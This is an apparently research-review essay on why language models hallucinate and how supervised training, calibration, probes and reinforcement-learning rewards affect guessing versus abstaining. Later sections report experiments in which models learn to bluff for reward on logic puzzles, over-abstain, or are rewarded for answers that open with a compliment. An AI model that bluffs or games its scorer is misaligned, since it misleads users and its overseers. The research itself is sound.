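They then let the student write its own answers during training, with a teacher that had the full solution. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored about 40% lower on the 2024 AIME after this training, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning raised its score slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0. Removing the long working from the teacher's solution reduced the damage. Updating the teacher along with the student increased it, as each became more confident in turn.

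To test whether the loss of expressed doubt itself lowered scores, Kim and colleagues penalized ten doubt words during reinforcement learning, without an informed teacher. Scores fell again, though by less. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, fine-tuned models on their own correct solutions, written under an instruction not to express doubt. On the AIME, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student fell from 50.0% to 30.0%, and the 32-billion-parameter one from 80.0% to 43.3%. Suppressing doubt therefore seems to lower scores even without hidden information, although answers in the penalty experiment were also shorter, so the amount of written reasoning may still matter.

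The same training can also help. On chemistry questions, a student with an informed teacher improved quickly while writing shorter answers. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of tasks, since the chemistry set has only six main types of problem. Once a student has learned six methods, the teacher's solution contains little that the student couldn't work out itself.

Words like "wait" help a model catch its own mistakes, but a reader can't use them to judge how far to trust the final answer. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied that question more directly in *The Illusion of Certainty* by having models end each answer with a stated confidence, such as 0.85. A teacher that has seen the solution can justifiably state a confidence near 1, and the student learns to state it too. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the extra context makes the teacher succeed more often, the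 teacher's success rate is too high a target for the student's confidence. This result follows almost directly from the assumption, but it identifies the problem exactly.

They overstate how well their measurements support the claim. On science questions, one such method raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from 90% to 97%, but its accuracy rose from 31% to 49%, so the gap between the two shrank. This happened in all eight comparisons they report, although they say the training makes overconfidence worse. The better evidence is that confidence sometimes became less informative. On tasks that use software tools, the chance that a right answer had a strictly higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from about 40% to 9%. The same method sometimes improved this figure with the other model or the other set of tasks.

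In Zhang and colleagues' remedy, the student still learns its reasoning from the informed teacher, but the confidence it is trained to state is its own success rate. They measure this rate by having the student attempt each question several times without the extra context and checking the answers. If it succeeds in three of eight attempts, the target is 0.375. The stated confidence therefore no longer depends on the solution, which the student still can't see. On the tool-use tasks, this reduced the gap between Qwen3-8B's confidence and its accuracy from 32 percentage points to less than 1, while accuracy rose from 67.6% to 70.6%.

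## Whether models can tell what they do not know

Zhang and colleagues trained a model to state its own success rate as its confidence. This can work on new questions only if the model has some internal signal that distinguishes the questions it will probably get right from the others. Premise 4 assumes that this signal exists, which the argument's proposed remedy requires but its explanation of why models hallucinate does not.

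Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions, but nothing in its internal state, not even the topic, separates those 60 from the other 40. Training can change how often the model abstains, but it will abstain equally often on both groups. If it abstains half the time, it gives about 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 60% of its answers are still right. If its internal state perfectly separated the two groups, it could give 60 right answers and abstain on the rest.

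Real models have some signal of what they do not know. After Wee and Baghdadi trained a model to abstain where it had previously failed, about 91% of the answers it still gave to new questions were right. It's less clear what the signal is and when it fails.

### Probabilities and self-assessment

The probability a model gives to an answer is an obvious candidate for a signal of whether it knows that answer. A model that imitates a demonstrator as well as possible states its guesses as flatly as the answers it knows, but it gives them different probabilities. Imitation can therefore cause hallucination without destroying the signal, as long as what the model writes doesn't reflect it.

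Researchers at Anthropic gave early evidence for such a signal in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the format was right. For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then measured P(True), the probability it assigned to that answer being correct. They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without seeing a proposed answer. The models predicted P(IK) well and could partly do so on new kinds of task, though with poor calibration. P(IK) is closer to what the cure needs, because a model deciding whether to answer or abstain hasn't written an answer yet.

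A model's answer when asked whether it knows something can conflict with how it responds to the question itself. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but claimed ignorance when the researchers put "Do you know the answer?" in front of the same question. In another example, the model declined to answer the plain question but gave a detailed false answer to the "do you know" version.

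Fine-tuning may also make the probabilities less informative. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) examined wrong answers to questions that a model had shown it could answer. About 20% of these errors had a probability of 0.5 or more in the pretrained Mistral 7B, a small open model, and 0.9 or more in the version tuned to follow instructions. Gao's argument would predict a change in this direction, but the comparison doesn't isolate imitation, since instruction tuning can include other kinds of training and may sharpen all the probabilities.

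### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look for the signal in the model's activations, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these vectors and predicts something about the text, such as whether an answer is correct. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models answer questions freely, marked the answers right or wrong, and trained probes to predict the marks.

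They scored each signal by its AUC, which is the chance that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives their results on TriviaQA for two instruction-tuned models. The last column converts the Mistral figures into the share of wrong answers the model could withhold while still giving 90% of its right ones, assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

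| Signal | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Wrong answers withheld (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token score over the whole response | 0.60 | 0.66 | 18% |
| P(True), applied to the answer itself | 0.74 | 0.73 | 36% |
| Lowest token score within the answer itself | 0.75 | 0.79 | 37% |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 39% |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.83 | 57% |

With the best probe, Mistral could therefore drop a little over half of its errors while losing a tenth of its right answers. That is useful, but a model that followed the probe perfectly would still hallucinate often. The probe at the end of the question is the most relevant to premise 4, because it works before the model has written anything. It predicts errors about as well as the probabilities the model assigns to its answer.

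A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into directions with recognizable meanings, and found directions that indicate whether the model recognizes a particular athlete or film. They found these directions in the pretrained model, but changing them also changed how often the chat version refused to answer. They suggest that chat fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. If so, pretraining supplies the signal, and later training can link it to refusal.

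Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that is on by default leads the model to reply that it lacks the information to answer. When the question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entities" feature switches that circuit off. The model declined to answer a question about an unknown person called Michael Batkin, but when the researchers activated the "known answer" features, it answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

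This is direct evidence that a deployed model's refusals can depend on an internal signal of ignorance, but it doesn't show how common the mechanism is. The full paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and describes its case studies as "existence proofs". The post also credits anti-hallucination training but doesn't specify whether that training used demonstrations, rewards or both.

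A familiar name doesn't guarantee that the model has the fact someone asks for. Anthropic found that the circuit can misfire when Claude recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. The refusal switches off and the model makes something up. The same problem arises in Schulman's own example, where Han Solo is very familiar but the link from him to the title of his film is missing. A signal based on familiarity would encourage the guess that Schulman was worried about.

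### Facts a model holds but doesn't state

So far, the fact has either been in the model or not. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, replace this with a matter of degree. They take the right answers $R$ to a question and a set of plausible wrong ones $W$, score them all, and define knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

$$K = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in R}\sum_{b \in W}\mathbf{1}\big[S(a) > S(b)\big]$$

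The result depends on the scoring method $S$, which can be the probability of writing the answer, P(True) or a probe. Their example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
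| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Knowledge, $K$** | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The model will usually write "BMW", and will approve that answer if asked to check it. Yet the probe scores both right answers above all the wrong ones, so by this measure the model has perfect internal knowledge of the bus's maker. But ranking a right answer first doesn't always give the model good grounds to assert it. The probe's highest score here is only 0.465, so a rule that allowed assertions only above 0.5 would still make the model abstain.

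*Inside-Out* repeated this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Knowledge measured by the probe exceeded the best outside measure by 40% on average, with gaps of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 7.2% of questions, the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts, although the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one. Some of these cases are probably luck, especially where the model produced few alternatives. Still, a question can count as unknown after hundreds of failed attempts even though the model holds some information about the answer.

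Larger models show the same gap between storage and recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the passage that leads up to the fact, and counted the fact as encoded if the model could supply it more than half the time. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third when they did not reason first.

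Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because a model passes the encoding test by succeeding at either of two tasks but has to succeed on all four questions to pass the knowledge test. Recall also fails more often for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited, but it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group and only 63.3% in the second. Recall also depends on the direction of the question. A model may say where the band Oasis played their first gig but fail to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. When the researchers offered a choice of answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models seem to store the association but fail to retrieve it.

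According to Calderon and colleagues, reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models built for reasoning had encoded but couldn't recall directly. This is surprising because the questions don't require a chain of deductions. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons. One is that stating related facts helps a model recall the right one. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named the tenth king of Nepal after listing the first nine, but gave the wrong name when it answered immediately.

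Reasoning also helps simply by giving the model extra computation. The same model gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, but gave the correct year, 2018, when it could reason first. It also gave 2018 when the researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, but not when the phrase appeared only once. On 1,000 difficult questions, the repeated filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2%.

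These results fit poorly with Schulman's picture of a graph in which a link is either present or missing. Whether a model can follow a link depends on the direction of the question, the text before it and how much the model computes before answering. The same demonstration could therefore contain facts that a model can't recall when it answers immediately but can recall when it reasons first. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adds that reasoning models don't, by default, reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, so even a test with reasoning switched on can underestimate what they know.

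### Polar bear or Arctic fox

Small changes to a prompt can also affect whether a model recalls a fact. Simhi and colleagues asked three small models each trivia question six times and kept the questions that a model got right every time. They then asked these again with a different introduction. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to "create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate".

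Depending on the model, data set and type of prompt, between 4% and 14% of the reliably answered questions were answered wrongly in this way. The wording of the instruction may not be the only cause, because the new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing, but they compared overall scores under two phrasings, which can stay level if some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Simhi and colleagues started with questions that the model always got right, so answers could only change from right to wrong.

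Suppose a developer now adds the second prompt to the fine-tuning data, with "Polar bear" as the demonstrator's answer. In Schulman's picture this is harmless, because the link is already in the graph. In the derivation, however, the best copy abstains at each level of its signal as often as the demonstrators do at that level. If the signal is weak under this prompt, the example teaches the model to answer without hedging at that level, just as an entirely unknown fact would. The example may also help by making the polar bear easier to recall under this wording. None of these papers reports training a model on such cases to find out which effect is larger.

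If the signal is strong, the example doesn't teach guessing, but the model can still be certain of a wrong answer. Between 9% and 43% of the errors that Simhi and colleagues produced in this way were high-certainty, depending on the model, the data and the measure of certainty. They chose the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, so a careless choice of threshold doesn't explain the result. A model that answers "Arctic fox" with high certainty won't abstain, however well it has been trained to assert only what it is certain of. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), an earlier paper on the same kind of error, also found that methods based on uncertainty don't catch it.

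Probes did better on these cases than methods based on certainty. Evidence also suggests that failing to recall a fact differs internally from lacking it. Simhi and colleagues tried to correct errors on TriviaQA by shifting the activations in a direction associated with right answers. This fixed 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model had answered reliably before, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions it had never got right.

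Suppose developers test a model and then write "I don't know" for whatever it gets wrong. If they test with the second prompt, they will label Greenland's national animal as unknown and train the model to withhold something it can recall. The share of questions that fall between known and unknown depends on the test. It was 40% in Gekhman and colleagues' earlier test, but less than 6% in Simhi and colleagues' test, which used six similar attempts on different questions and models. Developers would do best to test a model with the kinds of prompt, and the amount of reasoning, that it will have in use.

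### New subjects and longer answers

A signal that works on trivia may fail on other tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten data sets and tested them on the other nine. Most probes did better than chance on the new data, but they rarely did better than the answer's own token scores, which need no training. The probes did carry over between tasks that use similar skills, such as general trivia and questions about film roles. This somewhat supports the argument about imitation, which is strongest for arbitrary facts, but it gives little reason to expect that a model trained to abstain on trivia will abstain when it should on mathematics.

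Self-assessment can be worse than chance on an unfamiliar task. On Winobias, which tests whether a model can identify whom a pronoun refers to, P(True) had an AUC of 0.45 for the instruction-tuned Mistral. This means the model's wrong answers tended to get slightly higher P(True) scores than its right ones.

Longer answers raise a problem of timing. Orgad and colleagues found a strong signal of whether the answer would be correct immediately after the prompt. It weakened as the model wrote and peaked again at the words that contain the answer. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", the best evidence comes at "Hartford", when the model has already written most of a sentence that expresses no doubt. The model could still add a doubt afterwards, or resolve the question in its reasoning before it answers. But each of these responses contained only one short answer. A biography may contain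 twenty separate claims, and a signal read before the first sentence can't identify which of them will be false. The model would need a new signal for each claim, which these experiments didn't test.

Early errors in a long text also make later ones more likely. *Thinking to Recall* used a model with web search to check every fact in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning. On one set of questions, the final answer was right 71.1% of the time when all these facts were true and 32.2% when at least one was false. Hard questions account for part of this difference, since they produce more false facts and more wrong answers. But among attempts at the same question, those with a false fact in the reasoning were still right less often. So a reasoning model needs a signal of uncertainty about the facts it recalls while reasoning, as well as about its final answer.

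## Why reinforcement learning could correct the guessing, and whether it is needed

Premise 5 is that scoring the model's own answers will make whether it asserts something depend on its signal that it doesn't know. Imitation does this only where the demonstrator's gaps in knowledge match the model's. Whether scoring works depends on how the answers are scored.

### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns $r$, an abstention earns $a$ and a wrong answer earns $w$. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $pr + (1-p)w$ on average. This is more than $a$ when

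$$p > \frac{a-w}{r-w}$$

| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The second row is ordinary accuracy, under which guessing scores better on average than abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right. The fourth row has the same effect despite looking much stricter, because adding 3 to each score and dividing by 5 gives the second row. The threshold for guessing depends only on where the score for abstaining falls between the scores for a wrong answer and a right one.

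In the earlier example, the model finds 20 answers equally plausible, and the best copy of a well-informed demonstrator answers 90% of the time. If reinforcement learning gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, a guess earns −0.9 on average, so the best policy is never to guess. If the model also has a signal that identifies the questions with only one plausible answer, the best policy is to answer all of those. The demonstrator's knowledge no longer affects the calculation, which is the main reason to think premise 5 could be true.

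The reward can't make up for a model's inability to tell which questions it can answer, though. If a model can answer 60 of 100 questions but can't tell which 60, rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer make it do best by answering all 100. With rewards of 2, 0 and −3, answering everything and abstaining on everything score the same. With any harsher penalty, the model does best by abstaining on everything, including the 60 questions it could have answered.

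Gao claimed that reward is highest when the model is calibrated. The formula supports only the weaker claim that the model has to put each question on the correct side of one confidence threshold. With rewards of 2 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong answer, a model can earn the maximum by giving equally unhedged answers when it is 61% sure and when it is 99% sure, which leaves a reader unable to tell them apart.

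Hedged answers could separate them, but only if their scores are chosen carefully. Suppose a flat answer earns 1 if right and −3 if wrong, abstaining earns 0, and a hedged answer earns half of each flat score, 0.5 or −1.5. Hedging is then never strictly the best choice, because its average score is always half the flat answer's. If the flat answer's average is positive, the flat answer is better, and if it is negative, abstaining is better. If a hedged answer instead earned 0.6 when right and −0.9 when wrong, hedging would be best whenever the chance of being right is between 0.6 and 0.84.

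### One algorithm, two habits

Kang and colleagues tested rewards as well as demonstrations. They used PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, to train Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with a fifth option for abstaining, and on trivia questions where the model could reply "I don't know". They tried two reward schemes. Both gave 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but one gave 0 for abstaining and the other gave −3.

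Both models favored the right answer on familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model abstained more often and the second guessed at random more often. A random choice among four letters earns −1.75 on average, which is worse than 0 but better than −3, so each model moved toward the best policy for its reward.

This is good evidence for premise 5 when the reward is well chosen. But RL can also teach a model to guess, since changing one number in the reward reversed the model's behavior, with the same questions and algorithm. Kang and colleagues say that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions and that partly familiar ones need more study. The partly familiar questions are the ones where a threshold of 0.6 would matter.

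Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give some evidence about the middle range. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on factual questions accompanied by retrieved documents, with 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and tried three rewards for abstaining:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold from the formula | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
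| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstention rose with its reward, as the formula predicts. The size of the changes is also informative. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 removed 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones. About 63% of the answers the model gave up would therefore have been right, which is between the two thresholds of 50% and 75%. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 cost only 1.1 points of right answers and removed 7.5 points of wrong ones. A model that abstained at random would have lost nearly 6 points of right answers in that step, so this one was using some signal. (These are net differences between separately trained models, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight.)

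### When the scorer can't tell

The formula assumes that the scorer recognizes every wrong answer. Suppose it catches only a fraction $d$ of them and scores the rest as right. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, a wrong answer then earns $1-2d$ on average, and for $d$ of at least one half the threshold becomes

$$\frac{2d-1}{2d}$$

A scorer that catches 80% of errors lowers the confidence threshold for guessing from 0.5 to 0.375. One that catches only half lowers it to 0, so guessing earns a positive reward on average whenever the model has any chance of being right.

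According to The Decoder, Schulman acknowledged that people who rate answers may lack the information to check a claim, and that RL from human feedback relies on "what's convincing, what sounds right". Long answers are also harder to score because they are rarely entirely wrong. A hundred lines of code might contain one error, and a statement can mislead without being false.

The formula also explains why it mattered to Schulman that rankings don't show how much better one answer is than another. Every rater might rank a right answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer. That ranking fits scores of 1, 0.9 and −1, which give a threshold of 0.95, just as well as it fits scores of 1, −0.9 and −1, which give a threshold of 0.05.

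Reward models can also have the fault that RL is supposed to correct. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct. The models learned to score unfamiliar answers highly when all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were correct, and to give them low scores when all were incorrect. Like a model that answers questions, a reward model learned a default for cases it couldn't judge.

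They then tested what this does to RL on biographies and plot summaries. An automatic fact-checker gave each response 2 points for every true claim and −3 for every false one, so including a claim raises the expected score only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. Running the checker throughout RL would have been too slow and expensive, so they trained two reward models to predict its scores, both starting from Llama 2 7B. One was trained on responses written by GPT-3.5, and the other on responses written by Llama 2 7B itself. There was no reason to expect GPT-3.5's knowledge to match Llama 2 7B's.

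The reward model trained on GPT-3.5's responses vastly overrated text about unfamiliar subjects. The cause is the same hidden-information problem, now in the reward model's training. GPT-3.5 can write true statements that Llama 2 can't verify, and when these get high scores, the reward model learns that unfamiliar claims tend to be good. The other reward model, which Kang and colleagues call conservative, had the same knowledge as the model that wrote its training responses. The claims it couldn't verify were mostly wrong, so it learned to score them low.

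| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on human-written text | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then RL with the GPT-3.5-based reward model | 53% | 54% |
| SFT, then RL with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Even the overrating reward model helped a little. The conservative one helped much more, and the language model still made about as many true claims as after SFT, or more. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, it no longer invented a yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy, and described the series in one sentence as short films featuring puppets.

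Goldberg suggested a scorer that doesn't have to judge answers from memory. The developer keeps the human-written answers but uses them to check the model's answers instead of training the model to copy them. A second model compares the model's answer with the human one to see whether they mean the same thing or whether one contains facts that the other lacks. Comparing two supplied texts is a grounded task, which he thought ordinary supervised training could teach well. The demonstrator's extra knowledge then does no harm, because the model isn't trained to reproduce it.

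### A model that never abstains

Goldberg's reason for teaching a model to write "I don't know" before RL was that RL can't reward an answer the model never gives.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive a formula that shows how serious the problem is. They use GRPO, an RL algorithm in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer in a group is a wrong guess, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing. Applied to abstention, the formula gives the expected push towards abstaining on a question as

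$$(n-1)\,h\,(1-h)\,\Delta$$

where $n$ is the number of answers in the group, $h$ is the probability that the model abstains, and $\Delta$ is how much more abstaining earns than answering on average. With groups of eight, a model that abstains 10% of the time produces a mixed group on 57% of questions. At 0.1%, it does so on fewer than 1% of questions, and the push is about 90 times weaker.

The supervised training before RL only needs to get the model to abstain sometimes, so that RL has some abstentions to reward. Training on randomly placed "I don't know" answers would do this, even though Kang and colleagues found that it doesn't teach a model when to abstain. Modern chat models may not need this supervised step. Those that Wei and colleagues started from already abstained on about 15% of questions when prompted, although earlier fine-tuning may well have taught them to.

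*Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, an undated blog post, takes another approach. Its starting model, Qwen3-8B, usually answered questions about invented researchers as if they were real. The experimenter began some replies with a note that made the model deny knowing the person. The preferred examples were denials for invented researchers and informative answers for famous ones. A reward model learned to tell preferred from rejected replies without seeing the note. Because it gives a graded score, it can in principle favor a reply that expresses slightly more doubt than the others, even if none is a full denial. After about 300 steps of RL, Qwen3-8B expressed much more doubt about invented researchers, according to the post.

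An earlier attempt in the same post overcorrected, and the model began to deny knowing real people. Its training data contained unequal numbers of real and invented people, and the reward had no upper limit. The experimenter fixed this by balancing the data and training the model to match the typical scores of preferred replies instead of maximizing the score. The post describes one small experiment on a narrow task, but Goldberg had worried about this same failure.

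Bottman and Oblomkov produced a more extreme case with grade-school math problems. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was right on about 70% of the problems it answered. A right answer earned 1 point and an abstention 0. With a penalty of about 3 for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above about 75%. One run with this penalty continued to answer most problems. With a penalty of about 9, which raises the threshold to about 90%, the model was answering at most 3% of problems by the end of both runs.

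Under the formula, a model with a good signal should still have answered every problem it had more than a 90% chance of getting right, and the set presumably contained many easy ones. It seems that abstention spread to all the problems before the model learned which ones it was likely to get right. By then it was giving hardly any answers that could be rewarded, so it couldn't learn to start answering again. This is a weakness in premise 5, because training can get stuck at a policy that doesn't use the signal, even though the best policy depends on it.

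RL, like imitation, can also carry a habit over from one kind of question to another. In a second task, Bottman and Oblomkov had two models judge Python functions. Calling a function correct earned a fixed reward whether or not it had a bug. Calling it buggy earned more, but only if the model gave an input that made the function fail. When reporting a bug earned three times as much on average as calling a buggy function correct, both models found more bugs, but they accepted only 45% and 52% of the working functions, down from 80% and 74% before RL. A developer who rewards abstention too generously on hard questions could similarly make the model abstain on easy ones.

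### The penalty for change

Gao's objection to the standard penalty for drifting from the starting model is easy to check with the same kind of calculation. The policy that maximizes the reward minus this penalty is

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The starting model's probabilities therefore remain in the answer as a factor, and with them whatever it learned from imitation. In the example with 20 plausible answers and rewards of 1, 0 and −1, abstaining earns 0.9 more than guessing. The best penalized policy then abstains this often:

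| Strength of the penalty, $\beta$ | If the starting model abstains 10% of the time | If it abstains 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 89% |

A strong penalty can thus preserve most of the guessing, even after perfect training with a perfect scorer. The less often the starting model abstains, the weaker the penalty has to be for RL to correct the guessing, which is another reason to teach the model to say "I don't know" before RL begins.

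Lowering $\beta$ amplifies the effect of the scorer's errors, as Gao predicted. Suppose the scorer mistakenly gives an extra 0.9 to answers that open with a compliment, and the starting model does this 10% of the time. At $\beta = 0.2$, the share of answers that open with a compliment also rises to 91%. A careful choice of $\beta$ and an accurate scorer can still give good results, but the scorer has to be more accurate if the model has more guessing to unlearn.

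### Does it have to be reinforcement learning?

Goldberg's claim that developers "must use RL" is easier to defend because he defines RL broadly, explicitly including cases where an external scorer only picks the best of several answers. A commenter on his essay asked whether a supervised loss on such preferences could replace RL.

It can, at least in principle. Rearranging the formula for the best penalized policy expresses the reward in terms of the policy itself, as $\beta \log(p^*/p_{\text{SFT}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Substituting this into the usual loss for reward models gives

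$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{SFT}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{SFT}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This is the loss of direct preference optimization, a common form of preference tuning. It needs no separate reward model, and the model doesn't have to write new answers during training.

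To discourage guessing, a developer could sample the model's answers in advance and pair each one with "I don't know", preferring the answer if it is right and the abstention if it is wrong. On questions where the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, training on these pairs makes it more likely to answer than before only if more than half of the samples were right. Counting each pair with a wrong answer 1.5 times raises that threshold to 0.6, the same as under rewards of 2 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong answer. This method is RL by Goldberg's definition, though most researchers would call it preference tuning instead.

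Other methods use only the ordinary SFT loss, without preferences. Wei and colleagues tested a version of R-Tuning, which trains a model to write "I don't know" for questions it has failed to answer correctly. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" if none of the samples was right, and fine-tuned as usual. The table gives their averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct over four sets of factual questions, without retrieved documents. The last column is the share of attempted answers that were right.

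| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| SFT on reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| RL with rewards 1, −1, −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| RL with rewards 1, 0, −1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

Ordinary SFT removed abstention and raised the share of wrong answers, as the argument about imitation predicts. R-Tuning, which used the same loss with different labels, produced fewer than half as many wrong answers as ordinary SFT and far fewer than RL with a reward that treated abstentions as errors. So RL is neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing false answers.

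But RL with a separate score for abstaining was clearly the best method here. It abstained about as often as R-Tuning, and its share of right answers was 11 percentage points higher. R-Tuning's answers were no more reliable than those of the model before training, so it had mostly made up for the damage from copying reference answers. R-Tuning also generalized badly. On grade-school math problems, which weren't in the training data, it abstained 91% of the time and got 2.4% right, compared with 83% for the model before training and 84.6% for the RL model.

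This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the two methods used different thresholds for when to answer. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, answering has a positive expected reward only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. R-Tuning kept the reference answer for any question the model got right even once in 256 attempts, so it trained the model to answer questions it had almost no chance of getting right. R-Tuning also trained on reference answers instead of the model's own reasoning. That probably explains much of its collapse on math, since ordinary SFT on reference answers got only 16.3% right there.

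Wei and colleagues also tried rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own reasoning. For questions the model sometimes got right, they trained it on a correct attempt, and for the rest, on an attempt that ended in "I don't know". The model kept most of its ability in math, getting 79.5% right. But on the factual questions, 56.8% of its answers were wrong, slightly more than before training.

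If a model answers a question correctly 2% of the time, 256 attempts will almost certainly include at least one success. Training on that success alone leaves out about 250 failures. The model wrote the answer, but whoever selected it knew the correct one, so the selection contains information the model lacked. RL with a penalty for errors also scores the failures. A supervised method can account for them too, by counting them and using "I don't know" as the training answer wherever the success rate is too low.

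Gekhman and colleagues and Becker and colleagues reduced false answers by supervised training alone, but their methods, too, used information about the model's own performance. Without that information, neither supervised training nor RL is reliable. Supervised training failed when Kang and colleagues placed the labels at random, and Bottman and Oblomkov found something similar for RL.

Their test used logic puzzles in which the model could earn a small certain reward by bluffing, or a larger one by giving a valid argument. In one version, a program checked the argument. In the other, a lottery rewarded honest attempts at random, as often on average as the starting model succeeded. Among nine matched pairs of runs in which bluffing earned more at first, five of the checked runs ended mostly honest, while all nine lottery runs ended in bluffing. The checked models got better at the puzzles,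 so honest attempts began to earn more than bluffing. This kind of improvement is less available for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because practice on some doesn't help with others.

Goldberg's "must" is wrong about RL in the narrow sense, because developers can sample a model's answers and use what they learn in a supervised loss. It is close to right in his broad sense, because developers who compare those answers with a reference are scoring them, even if the next step is ordinary SFT.

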